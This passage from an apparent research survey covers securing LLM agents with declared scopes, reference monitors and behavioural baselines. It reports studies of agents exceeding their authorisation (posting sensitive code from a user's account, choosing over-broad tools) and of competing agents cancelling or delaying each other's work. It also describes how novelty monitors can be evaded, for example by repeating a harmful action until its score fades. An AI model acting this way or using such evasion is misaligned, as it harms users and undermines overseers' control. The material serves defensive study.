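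In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts had no effect and the 1.0% attack success rate does not measure monotonic confinement. That rate depended on how well GPT-4o drafted and revised the policies, and on strict enforcement of them. Policies that GPT-4o drafted from the user's request and never revised already cut attack success to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions was more secure than approving them all, and human review of the opening policy and every expansion brought attack success to zero.

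Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. That share is probably low partly because the test setup always allowed harmless read-only tools. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped those too.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing the four permissions into the agent's prompt, instead of enforcing them at a gateway, is weak protection, for reasons Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) explain in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. Ordinary software keeps code separate from data, but the list of permissions and a malicious ticket reach the model through the same channel. By default, agents can also call any of their tools at any time, so anyone who gains control of the model can use them all.

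*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well a prompt keeps agents from choosing forbidden tools. Its 200 tasks tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, a supposed chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The models had 71 to 182 tools to choose from, some of them forbidden. The study tested them with no guidance, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, and with a proxy that removed forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

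| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design and would have been the same for any model, since a model cannot pick a tool that is not on its list. If it names a hidden tool anyway, the proxy checks again when the call arrives and refuses it. The other columns count tool choices, not completed harm. They also overstate what an agent that could decline would do, because the test forced the models to choose a tool.

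In a further test without that constraint, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt as a restraint, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests differed from the adversarial tasks, but the forced choice may well account for part of Haiku's 11.5%. Even so, compliance varies greatly between models, and a company cannot easily predict it. The proxy refused no permitted call, but its effect on legitimate requests was mixed. Compared with the prompt alone, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

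Two of those models are small and date from 2024, but current ones overstep as well. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

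More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). A defence designed only to detect attackers would therefore miss many of these cases.

AuthorizationBench counts only the oversteps listed in each task's definition, but every task also includes a pressure to overstep. The 19.2% is therefore not the rate in everyday work, although Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one such overstep. The benchmark deliberately leaves the prohibited actions technically possible, and Zhang and colleagues tested no enforcement, so the results do not show how many oversteps a scope would have prevented. A scope without permission to post would have stopped the forum reply, but other cases would need finer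 rules, such as allowing the agent to delete some files but not others.

Agents also tend to use more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. In each one, the agent has six tools that could do the job, three of which have broader powers than necessary. To answer a question about the user's calendar, for instance, an agent might search the whole workspace, including emails and files. The narrow tools have temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the benchmark measures how often the agent uses a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

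Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and three in fewer than 10%. Tool failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in 5 scenarios, tried one narrow tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35. All six tools were authorised, so none of this broke a rule, and some users might even approve of the switch after two failures. Instructions in the prompt helped, but less so once tools had failed. A scope that excludes the broad tools rules out the switch in advance, but the agent gets stuck if the narrow ones really are broken.

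### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

An agent can be allowed to use a tool without being allowed every use of it. In June 2026 an audit examined the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the actual values in each call and refuses the call unless a rule authorises those values. In a demonstration, LangChain's default settings executed an unauthorised payout, while a gate that checked the values refused the identical call. Developers can add such a gate themselves.

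With those defaults, a support agent that has the refund tool can request a refund of any amount to anyone, and the payment service is the only thing that might reject it. The proxy in Uppala's study has the same limitation. It compares the tool's subject area with the agent's role, so it stops an analytics agent from issuing refunds but would not stop a payments agent from sending $5,000 to a stranger.

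The AgentDojo tests suggest that checking the arguments of tool calls is worthwhile. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a tool filter, which asks a language model which tools a task needs and removes the others. The filter let more attacks succeed and reduced task success more than Progent did. An attacker can still use any tool the filter keeps, with any arguments, and the task fails if the filter removes a tool it needs.

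Rules can check more than whether an amount exceeds a maximum. CaMeL, which *ConfGuard* (2026) places in the same family as Progent, tracks where each value came from. A rule could use this to permit a refund to an account number from the customer's record but refuse one to a number from the ticket's text. *ConfGuard* protects agents that plan machine maintenance, and it refuses values that are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine.

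Such checks need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) takes a benchmark whose tools accept calls that break the written policy, and adds small tests of the calls' arguments and the state of the database. Task success rose in some cases because the tests blocked changes the agent could not have recovered from. For the support agent, a rule against refunding the same order twice would work this way.

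### What the guarantee assumes

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them. A scope check guarantees that no call outside the policy gets past the monitor. Whether that protects the company depends on what the policy allows and what the monitor doesn't cover.

The guarantee holds only if no action can bypass the monitor, even during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requirement is called *complete mediation*. Progent's proxy version does not meet it because it cannot protect tools built into an agent product. Monitors of tool calls also cover only the actions that an agent declares, so *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on all the channels an isolated agent can use to send or receive anything. Kairos's monitor can also delay some effects while their legitimacy is unclear, whereas a simple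 monitor would have to permit or refuse them immediately.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls while a tool is running, so it can block a harmful action hidden inside a permitted tool call and let the rest of the call continue. Where its fixed rules give no answer, a language model judges whether the action is necessary and safe, which loses some of the predictability that makes scopes attractive. It reuses that judgement for the rest of the run and may extend a permission from one file to its folder. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of remembered decisions, because such decisions can stay in force after the authority behind them has ended, unless the system updates them.

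The credentials also need protection. If the token for the helpdesk's service account sits in a file that the support agent can read, the agent can contact the helpdesk software directly and bypass the gateway. Uppala's proxy assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs agents' identity tokens or tampered with the registry of tools. It also doesn't protect against an agent passing work to a second agent with broader permissions. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, adds that the agent must not be able to change the policy or issue approvals, and that the path from the monitor to the tools needs the same protection from tampering as the monitor.

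Finally, the policy and the facts it relies on have to be right. *Agenra* checks calls with a program written in Lean, a language that lets programmers prove properties of their code. The proofs cover how the monitor applies the policy, but they can't supply a missing rule or correct a wrong fact. If the company's directory gives the wrong address for customer 310, the monitor follows its rule correctly and lets the email go to a stranger.

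A rule can also break while it is running. The system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* lets a company choose in advance whether a broken rule allows the call or counts as a failed check. Only the second option is consistent with fail-safe defaults. For example, if a rule compares each refund with the order total and the total is missing, the first option lets the agent refund any amount.

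## Can a baseline detect a failure that has never happened before?

Yes, if the failure differs from normal behaviour in something the baseline measures. Software builds the baseline from normal behaviour, so nobody needs to have seen or predicted the failure. The support agent's first deletion of a customer record stands out because the agent has never called that function. If the agent issues a refund before reading the record, that also stands out, because no normal trace has the calls in that order.

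A baseline cannot detect a new failure during a *cold start*, when the agent has too little history to establish what is normal. It also cannot detect a new failure that consists of familiar steps. For example, the agent's first refund to the wrong claimant is a new failure for the company, but everything the monitor records about it is ordinary.

Many failures are new only in subtle ways, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* measures how well a baseline copes with them. Its main test uses simulated airline and retail customers. Just before each step, the detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network from which the next action follows. It compares these activations, *h_t*, with their mean **μ** and standard deviation **σ** in successful runs, across all *d* dimensions:

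*z_t* = ‖(*h_t* − **μ**) / **σ**‖ / √*d*.

A run's score is its largest *z_t*. The detector does not learn from any failed runs, yet it achieved an AUROC of 0.787, where 0.5 is chance. For failures in which no tool returned an error, its AUROC was 0.624, with a 95% interval of 0.523 to 0.720. Novelty therefore provides some information about failures the detector has never seen, but little when no tool returns an error.

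### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble known examples than at finding meaningful novelty. A spam filter learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, and new spam usually resembles old spam. An anomaly detector learns only from legitimate examples, so it must treat anything unlike them as suspect. This works only if the examples cover nearly all legitimate behaviour, and network traffic is too varied for that. They also describe a "semantic gap", since the detector flags unusual activity but the operator still has to work out whether it matters. They suspect that anomaly detection is better suited to finding variations on known attacks than entirely new ones, although it is usually promoted for finding new ones.

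Agent researchers also disagree about this. *TrajAD* takes a view similar to Sommer and Paxson's, that models need exposure to failures to draw reliable boundaries, so it trains on both normal and anomalous runs. *BlindGuard* (2025), by contrast, learns only from normal exchanges within a group of agents and aims to find malicious members whatever the attack. Training without examples of attacks still requires assumptions about what an attack will look like, and *BlindGuard* warns that existing detectors of this kind rely on assumptions about anomalies that don't fit malicious agents.

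One reply to Sommer and Paxson is that an agent with a fixed job varies much less than a network does. If the agent has only a handful of legitimate workflows, a monitor that checks the order of steps, as TraceAegis does, can learn from examples of nearly all of them. Sommer and Paxson themselves recommend giving a detector a narrow task. This reply works for the support agent but not for a general assistant whose tasks change every day.

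Another approach is to check whether an action makes sense for the task, as well as whether it is unusual. *Trajectory Guard* looks for both badly formed plans and plans that don't suit the task, and it caught 86% to 92% of failures in collections outside its benchmark. However, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that those collections contained no benign traces. The result therefore doesn't show how often the detector would flag good work.

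Abbasi and colleagues tested a purely semantic check called AlignmentCheck. It gives a language model the original request and the steps taken so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves a purpose the user never gave the agent. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 without any training on that benchmark. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a language model asked to judge whether a run had succeeded did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.433. The different kinds of failure probably explain much of this gap. A hijacked agent does something the user did not request, whereas most of the failed customer-service agents gave up and politely handed over to a human, which can also happen in a successful run.

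Semantic checks narrow the gap that Sommer and Paxson describe by adding a standard other than the agent's past. *MCPShield* (2026), for example, monitors the outside servers that supply an agent's tools. It has a language model rate changes in a server's behaviour from 1 to 5, with the instruction that change alone is not malicious. A high rating requires risky side effects or a conflict with the tool's description. That description is a written statement of what the tool should do, so the comparison that decides the rating is closer to a scope check than to a baseline.

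### Most firsts are harmless

Agents do new things all the time, and an old statistical method estimates how often. According to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a type nobody has seen yet:

P(next is new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

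where *n* is the number of observations so far and *f*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If many types have appeared only once, the sample has clearly not exhausted the rare ones, and more are likely to follow.

Suppose an agent has made 10,000 calls, and 120 types of call appear only once among them. The chance that its next call is of a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. At 5,000 calls a day, that is about 60 calls of new types a day. This rate falls as the agent gets through the remaining types, provided its work stays the same. If the initial rate held for 30 days and one of these calls was harmful, a team that reviewed them all would check about 1,800 calls, all but one of them harmless.

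The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If the support company counts only the name of the function, its agent has five possible types. After 9,995 calls without a deletion, the agent has used each of the other four many times. No type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, yet the next call could still be a deletion. If a type also includes the product, the reason for the refund and the size of the payment, the baseline can detect many more first-time failures, but also many more harmless events, such as the first refund for a broken lamp. The counts don't show which new types are harmful.

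Software testers use the same estimate to judge what they may have missed. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's different behaviours as species, and generating test inputs as a search for new ones. If testing has exposed no error so far, the chance that the next input exposes one should be no greater than the chance that it reveals a new species. By the same reasoning, 1.2% is an upper estimate for failures that are new types of call. It does not cover a refund to the wrong claimant, because the agent makes that type of call every day.

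### How grith scores novelty

The designers of grith, a security proxy that scores the low-level operations of a running agent, found out how often novelty is harmless. The documentation page grith's *Behavioural anomaly* describes a filter that sorts calls into categories and keeps a separate history for each session. The filter gives no score until a session has at least 200 calls. After that, rarer categories score higher:

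| Category's share of the session's history | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Under 2% | 2.0 |
| Under 5% | 1.0 |

The filter can score only five categories of action, all of which can change authority on the machine. They include changing a file's ownership and accessing another process. Reads, writes and network calls count towards the history, but the filter never scores them.

An earlier version scored every operation that was not on a list of ordinary ones, and the designers had forgotten to include the creation of file links. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, creates a burst of links at the end of an installation, so a routine installation scored 3.0 and grith interrupted the user with a notice that the tool had not made a link before. The designers withdrew the rule and now leave the checking of links to other filters, which examine where a link is and what it points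 to.

This change also means that forgetting to list a category, which used to cause false alarms, now results in no alarm at all. If a dangerous kind of call is missing from the five categories, the filter will ignore it every time, including the first, even though baselines are supposed to be good at catching what nobody foresaw.

Novelty scores also fade with repetition. According to grith, the withdrawn rule stopped firing at about the seventh link, so an attacker only had to make the harmful link the eighth. Scores fade more slowly when there is more history. Suppose one of the five scored categories first appears after 200 calls of other kinds and then repeats without a break. If the filter compares each call with those before it, the published thresholds give the first call a score of 3, the next four a score of 2, the six after that a score of 1, and the twelfth no score. With a history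 of 1,000 calls, the most the filter keeps, the scores last for 50 repeats. Fading prevents endless alerts about harmless repeated actions, but the filter fades the scores of harmful actions in the same way. More generally, anyone who knows what behaviour a baseline treats as normal can try to imitate that behaviour.

### Cold start

The support agent's five-function baseline shows why a minimum history is necessary. With a 10-bit threshold, it alerts only when a function's estimated probability is below 1 in 1,024. On the first call, every function has a probability of 1/5 and a score of 2.3 bits. A first deletion can't trigger an alert until the agent has made 1,020 other calls, which takes 255 tickets at four calls each, or more than six hours at 40 tickets an hour.

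The company could lower the threshold to 5 bits, and then 28 calls would be enough. But if none of those calls was a refund, the first refund would raise the same alert as the first deletion. Nearly every action a new agent takes is the first of its kind, and the baseline provides no basis for treating one as more serious than another.

Some systems go through a cold start repeatedly. *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) describes this problem on Kubernetes, which runs programs in short-lived units called pods. During busy periods a pod may last from a few minutes to a few hours, but a profile needs hours or days of observation. If each pod has its own profile, the monitor spends most of its time learning. grith deliberately starts afresh with each session. A monitor that applied a rule like its 200-call minimum to tool calls would never score the support agent's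 four-call sessions.

The learning period can be short if the monitor has richer information. The activation-based detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* remained stable with a reference set of 5 successful runs instead of 21. But a company that rents a closed model usually has no access to its activations, and someone must also confirm that the reference runs succeeded. Only 64 of the 660 runs in the main test did.

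### Violations that become normal

Any behaviour in a baseline's history counts as normal, including the support agent's old habit of browsing unrelated customers' records. Even a small share of misconduct in that history can raise the threshold. Suppose the company sets the threshold so that 1% of past sessions would exceed it, but 2% of past sessions contained misconduct and scored higher than all the others. Half of the misconduct then falls below the threshold and passes as normal.

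A contaminated baseline can still work. The activation-based detector stayed useful when about 30% of its calibration runs were unlabelled failures. A violation that keeps recurring in the same form is probably harder to detect than assorted failures, because the baseline can learn it as normal.

A baseline that updates itself can also come to include misconduct that begins later. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose use of low-risk tools gradually fell from 75% of its actions towards 15%. One detector scored the difference between the agent's recent actions and its own accumulating history. The score rose to 0.388 about 210 steps after the drift began, then fell to 0.270 over the next 38 steps. It fell because the history now included so much of the new behaviour, even though the agent had not returned to its old behaviour.

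Fernandez proposes a reference that the monitor records when the agent is first authorised and never updates. The score measured against this reference didn't fade, but it took 206 steps to cross the chosen threshold of 0.20, and it rose only from 0.154 in the normal period to 0.217 at the end. Fernandez predicts that the updating detector's score would eventually fall almost to zero, but this is untested because the published results of the longer 1,000-step simulation cover only the frozen reference. A frozen reference also permanently includes any violation that was present when the monitor recorded it, and it becomes outdated when the agent's work legitimately changes.

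### What a clean record proves

Companies may also trust an agent simply because it has never failed, and the value of that record is easy to calculate. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 failure-free runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the expected volume of queries to estimate how many failures a deployment will produce. At 0.3%, the next 100,000 runs would include about 300 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to show it. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing its first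 1,000 without a failure.

A short record of clean runs is weak evidence that an action won't fail. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that can promote a type of action on a particular resource to trusted status after ten clean approvals, although 13 types never qualify. After ten clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 26%. According to the paper, the default threshold of ten is 3 to 15 times too permissive.

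The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. A thousand tickets that all ask about one delayed delivery provide little evidence about refunds. A new model, prompt or tool is a more basic problem, because the old runs then come from a different system. If the company edits the prompt to make the agent "resolve complaints without delay", and the agent begins to refund customers who only wanted an apology, the earlier 1,000 runs contain no evidence about how the agent responds to that instruction.

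*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of old requests and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It measures the change between versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

*D* = P(*g_t*(*x*) ≠ *g_t*₊₁(*x*)),

where *g_t*(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. If the support company replays 500 old tickets and 20 end in a different type of outcome, *D* is 4%. Suppose failure depended only on the type of outcome, and the replayed tickets were representative. The new version's failure rate could then be as high as 0.3% + 4%, or 4.3%, despite the old version's clean record. The 20 changed tickets may all be improvements, so someone has to inspect them. And if the new version pays $45 where the old one paid $30, both outcomes count as refunds and *D* doesn't register the difference.

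A company can run this test only if it knows about the update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in March 2023, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's service noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, although no update had been announced. Their forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no production monitor had raised an alert.

Known updates are easier to notice but still disrupt the baseline. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports an example from ordinary software, a service that manages parking spots. Before an update, the service's processor use stayed between 22% and 52%. Afterwards it often dropped to zero and at times came close to 100%. About ten minutes after the update, three separate drift tests all indicated that the pattern had changed, and the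 system recommended retraining. The update was legitimate, but the new behaviour was highly abnormal by the old baseline.

Hirschberg suggests asking whether a change in behaviour coincides with a recorded deployment, whether the agent's other habits have stayed the same, and whether its use of computing resources is still within the usual range. The type of deployment also matters. If an agent takes on a new access role two hours after someone revised its prompt, the revision doesn't explain the role, because prompts don't normally require new access. These questions help identify harmless updates, but they could also make a harmful one look harmless. The unwanted refunds after the prompt edit would coincide with a recorded change and leave most of the agent's habits intact.

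New tools cause a further problem for detectors that learn from labelled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors reversed when fewer than about 50% of test calls used a tool from the training data, so the detector that looked better in development became the worse choice. This happened because one detector left unfamiliar tools out of its counts and another gave them a placeholder whose meaning it had never learned. Hiding some tools at random during training largely removed the reversal. A plain baseline has an advantage because it can flag any unfamiliar tool, but it will also flag every tool the company adds on purpose.

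### Shared profiles and test runs

A new agent can avoid a cold start by using an existing profile. In the design Hirschberg describes, the profile belongs to the whole deployment, and each new pod inherits weeks or months of history from earlier pods. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells this design, and the article gives no detection results. The logic is still sound for identical copies of one agent. If the support company starts a tenth copy to handle a busy season, the behaviour of the first nine is good evidence of what it should do. But the shared profile also includes their faulty behaviour, and it doesn't help with the first copy of a new version.

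Profiles transfer less well between different agents. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent traces, and tested them on AgentDojo. None did better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52), although one had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, so the result doesn't apply directly to baselines of normal behaviour, but it shows that much of what a detector learns can be specific to one set of tools and tasks.

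*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares run lengths in two customer-service settings. In the airline tasks, failed runs were usually longer than successful ones, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.740. In the retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter, and the AUROC was 0.456. A shared rule that treats long runs as suspicious would therefore help detect failures in the airline tasks but be misleading in the retail tasks. The evidence for activations is mixed. They performed about as well across the two settings as within each, yet the paper concludes that the baseline doesn't transfer cleanly between domains or survive a change of agent, and that each deployment needs its own calibration and regular rechecks.

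The other remedy is to build the baseline from test runs before the agent starts work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running the same scenarios repeatedly to establish how much an agent's behaviour normally varies, with separate baselines for different kinds of scenario. Repeated runs are useful because a language model may handle the same ticket differently each time. If the support agent reads the customer record before replying in 47 of 50 test runs and skips it in 3, a later skip is unusual but has happened before. A single run of each ticket could have missed this behaviour or made it look standard.

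Staff can also inspect the traces from test runs and remove violations before the baseline learns from them. Forrest and colleagues built their profile of a mail program in much this way, from artificial messages, but a mail program has a narrower range of behaviour than an agent. Some of Zavrak's scores dropped sharply on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that a baseline built from staged tickets may do considerably worse on real ones. The company can reduce that gap by replaying real past tickets in a sandbox, where the agent's refunds move no money. It would still have to write tickets for the new product line by hand, since no customer has sent any yet.

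## What harm can an agent do within its declared scope?

The main objection to declared scopes is that a reference monitor blocks only the actions that the scope forbids, and an agent can do plenty of harm with permitted ones. Suppose customer 310 opens ticket 4821 and claims $30 for a broken lamp that someone else bought. All four of the agent's calls meet their conditions, so the monitor allows the refund. The refund rule limits the recipient and the amount but doesn't require the recipient to have bought the lamp.

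The refund rule caps each refund at $50 but not the number of refunds, so an agent stuck in a loop could refund customer 310 ten times, for a total of $500. The harm doesn't require an attacker either. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) notes that agents may expose sensitive data in routine use because they misjudge how sensitive it is or who will receive it.

### Agents that compete for shared resources

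Kanchi studied harm between agents that share a system, using eight models and two simulated workplaces. In the first workplace, two copies of the same model each have 12 rounds to prepare a software release on a shared pool of machines. Each agent's written assignment covers only its own pipeline, the series of jobs that its release has to pass. But the platform lets either agent cancel or restart any pipeline, and doing this to the other agent's pipeline reduces that agent's score from 100 to 0. Kanchi calls this a *crossing*.

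Nobody attacks these agents or tells them to interfere, so the pressure to overstep comes from the work itself, as in much of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. If *S_i* is an agent's own score and *S_j* the other's, its reward is

*R_i* = (1 − λ)*S_i* + λ(50 + (*S_i* − *S_j*)/2).

Only the agent's own result counts at λ = 0, and only the difference between the two agents' results counts at λ = 1. When λ = 1, an agent whose release fails while the other's succeeds receives 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels the other agent's release, both scores are 0 and it receives 50.

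The main experiment varies the reward (independent or competitive), whether the agent's list of options includes the action against the other pipeline, and whether the agent is told that action's consequence. Kanchi ran 52 episodes for each of the eight combinations with each of three models. The tool needed for a crossing was available in every episode. The figures are the number of episodes with a crossing.

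| Reward | Action listed | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent crossed unless the action was on its list, although it had the same tools and permissions throughout. Once the action was listed, competition alone had a statistically clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5, but also stating the consequence increased crossings in all three models. The agents' written reasoning fits this pattern: in the release pipeline, it referred to the reward formula or relative standing in 88% of crossings. The list therefore deserves as much attention as the permissions. A framework may by default list everything a role permits, and Kanchi points out that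 an insider could lengthen the list on purpose and leave a log that makes the agent appear responsible.

A crossing can probably occur without listing. In a smaller test in the second workplace, a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes without listing, although Kanchi writes in the text that no model did. In two of the unlisted conditions of the main experiment, GLM-5 also returned no text in about a third of its calls, so some of its zeros there may reflect missing answers.

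The smaller test also shows large differences between models. With the action listed and its effect stated, DeepSeek crossed in all ten episodes, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 in nine, Mistral Large 3 in at least six and Qwen3-Coder in three. GPT-6 Astra never crossed, but it returned no text on more than 90% of calls, so this is not evidence of restraint. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never crossed either, in 100 episodes across both workplaces. In 20 of those episodes the action was not listed, and older models hardly ever crossed in that condition. Each of these two newer models had only ten episodes of the exact test in which Sonnet 4.5 crossed nine times out of ten, and zero crossings in ten episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

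When the two newer models explained why they declined, they mostly cited harm or fairness. They mentioned that the resource belonged to someone else only about 28% of the time. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested. A company can't be sure that the models would show the same restraint when crossing a boundary looks harmless to them.

### What two defences stopped and missed

Kanchi tested defences in a revised version of the incident queue. Two agents each own one incident and must use a shared escalation slot to resolve it before a deadline. The system gives the slot to the incident rated more severe. If both agents behave properly, both finish with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline is avoidable. An agent can delay the other by lowering the severity rating of the other's incident, which is a crossing, or by exaggerating its own, which is not.

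One defence is a reference monitor that blocks any call on an incident not assigned to the caller. The other is a judge, a smaller language model that receives the call and the written assignments and decides whether to allow the call. Each cell below gives the number of episodes, out of 40, that had a crossing, followed by the number in which the other agent missed its deadline.

| Defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
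|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 crossed, 0 missed | 27 crossed, 15 missed | 24 crossed, 14 missed |
| Reference monitor | 0 crossed, 0 missed | 0 crossed, 0 missed | 0 crossed, 0 missed |
| Judge | 0 crossed, 0 missed | 0 crossed, 1 missed | 0 crossed, 0 missed |

The monitor's zero crossings follow from its design, since it refuses exactly what the experiment counts as a crossing. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, because blocked agents could have found another way to delay each other, but mostly did not. With the monitor, both agents finished in all 40 episodes for every model, compared with 16 episodes for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without a defence.

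The one remaining missed deadline came from an agent that exaggerated its own incident's severity. Agents did this a few times under each defence, and neither defence refused it. The judge did no better than a fixed rule because it decided according to which incident a call named. In a separate demonstration, it blocked a call that would have helped the other agent.

These results come from one independent researcher's simulations, which used two agents, clear assignments and one judge model with one prompt. A fault deleted the partial logs of 50 crashed Sonnet 4.5 episodes, so the count of undefended crossings may be slightly low. Exaggeration did little damage, probably because the schedule had slack, and it could do more in a busier queue.

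The monitor worked because its rules came from the assignments. If a company instead copies the platform's permissions into the declared scope, every crossing is within scope, so the monitor stops none of them.

### The same call, authorised and unauthorised

Without a record of who may do what, a legitimate call and an illegitimate one can look identical. *SudoBench* tests models on 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair use the same prompt, but the user or the environment has authorisation in only one, so the agent should comply in that one and refuse in the other. It passes only if it gets both right. A model that can't tell the two apart and complies with probability *p* each time passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. Without information about authorisation, all ten models passed fewer than 16% of pairs. With it, the highest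 pass rates were 67% to 73%, so the information helps a great deal, but models still often misapply it.

*Same Action, Different Justification* similarly compares pairs of irreversible tool calls. Both calls in a pair have the same tool, target and parameters, but only one has an authorised history. Keyword filters couldn't tell the calls apart in any pair. A language model acting as judge could when the difference in intent was visible, but it scored near zero on pairs that differed in what someone had delegated or in whether the chain behind the call could be verified. When the difference was in verifiability, it mostly allowed the unauthorised call. Stronger judge models also failed on those pairs, which suggests that their input lacked the necessary information.

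The study's own gate, Causal-Chain Authorization, receives trusted records of where a request came from, which scope was delegated and how far the audit trail extends. Under the test's assumptions, it separated the pairs in all five families, typically in 0.1 milliseconds. But a request with a valid chain can still contain false information. The wrong claimant's ticket came through the proper channel to the proper agent, so a gate that checks only the path would allow the refund.

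### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Better records would let a monitor stop that refund, but some policies are out of reach whatever the records contain. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved a limit on monitors that watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce only what computer scientists call *safety properties*. For these, one can judge each run by itself, and every violation becomes definite at some step. If *p*(σ) means that run σ complies, and σ[..*i*] is its first *i* steps, then

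¬*p*(σ) ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ ¬*p*(σ[..*i*]τ).

In words, a run that breaks the policy has a step *i* after which no continuation τ can put things right.

A ban on deletions is a safety property because the agent definitely violates it as soon as it attempts a deletion. Access rules that depend on a run's history are also safety properties, as Basin et al. (2012) note, so a monitor can enforce a cap on the day's refunds. "Refund only the buyer" is a safety property too. The monitor fails to stop the wrong refund because it can't tell whether the recipient is the buyer, not because of Schneider's limit.

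The limit does apply to a refund that the agent promises and never issues. The agent could still pay after any delay, so no step makes the violation definite. In Schneider's example of a seller who has taken payment, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. The support company could likewise bar the agent from opening another ticket while a promised refund is outstanding, provided that some component recognises the promise in the email.

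Other policies fail because nobody can tell from one run whether the agent broke them. Suppose the company forbids the agent to let a customer's age affect refunds. The agent pays a young customer $30 for a broken lamp and an older one $10 for the same complaint. The scope permits both amounts, and neither session on its own shows a violation. Schneider placed rules about information flow in this group because whether one value influences another depends on what would have happened if the first had been different.

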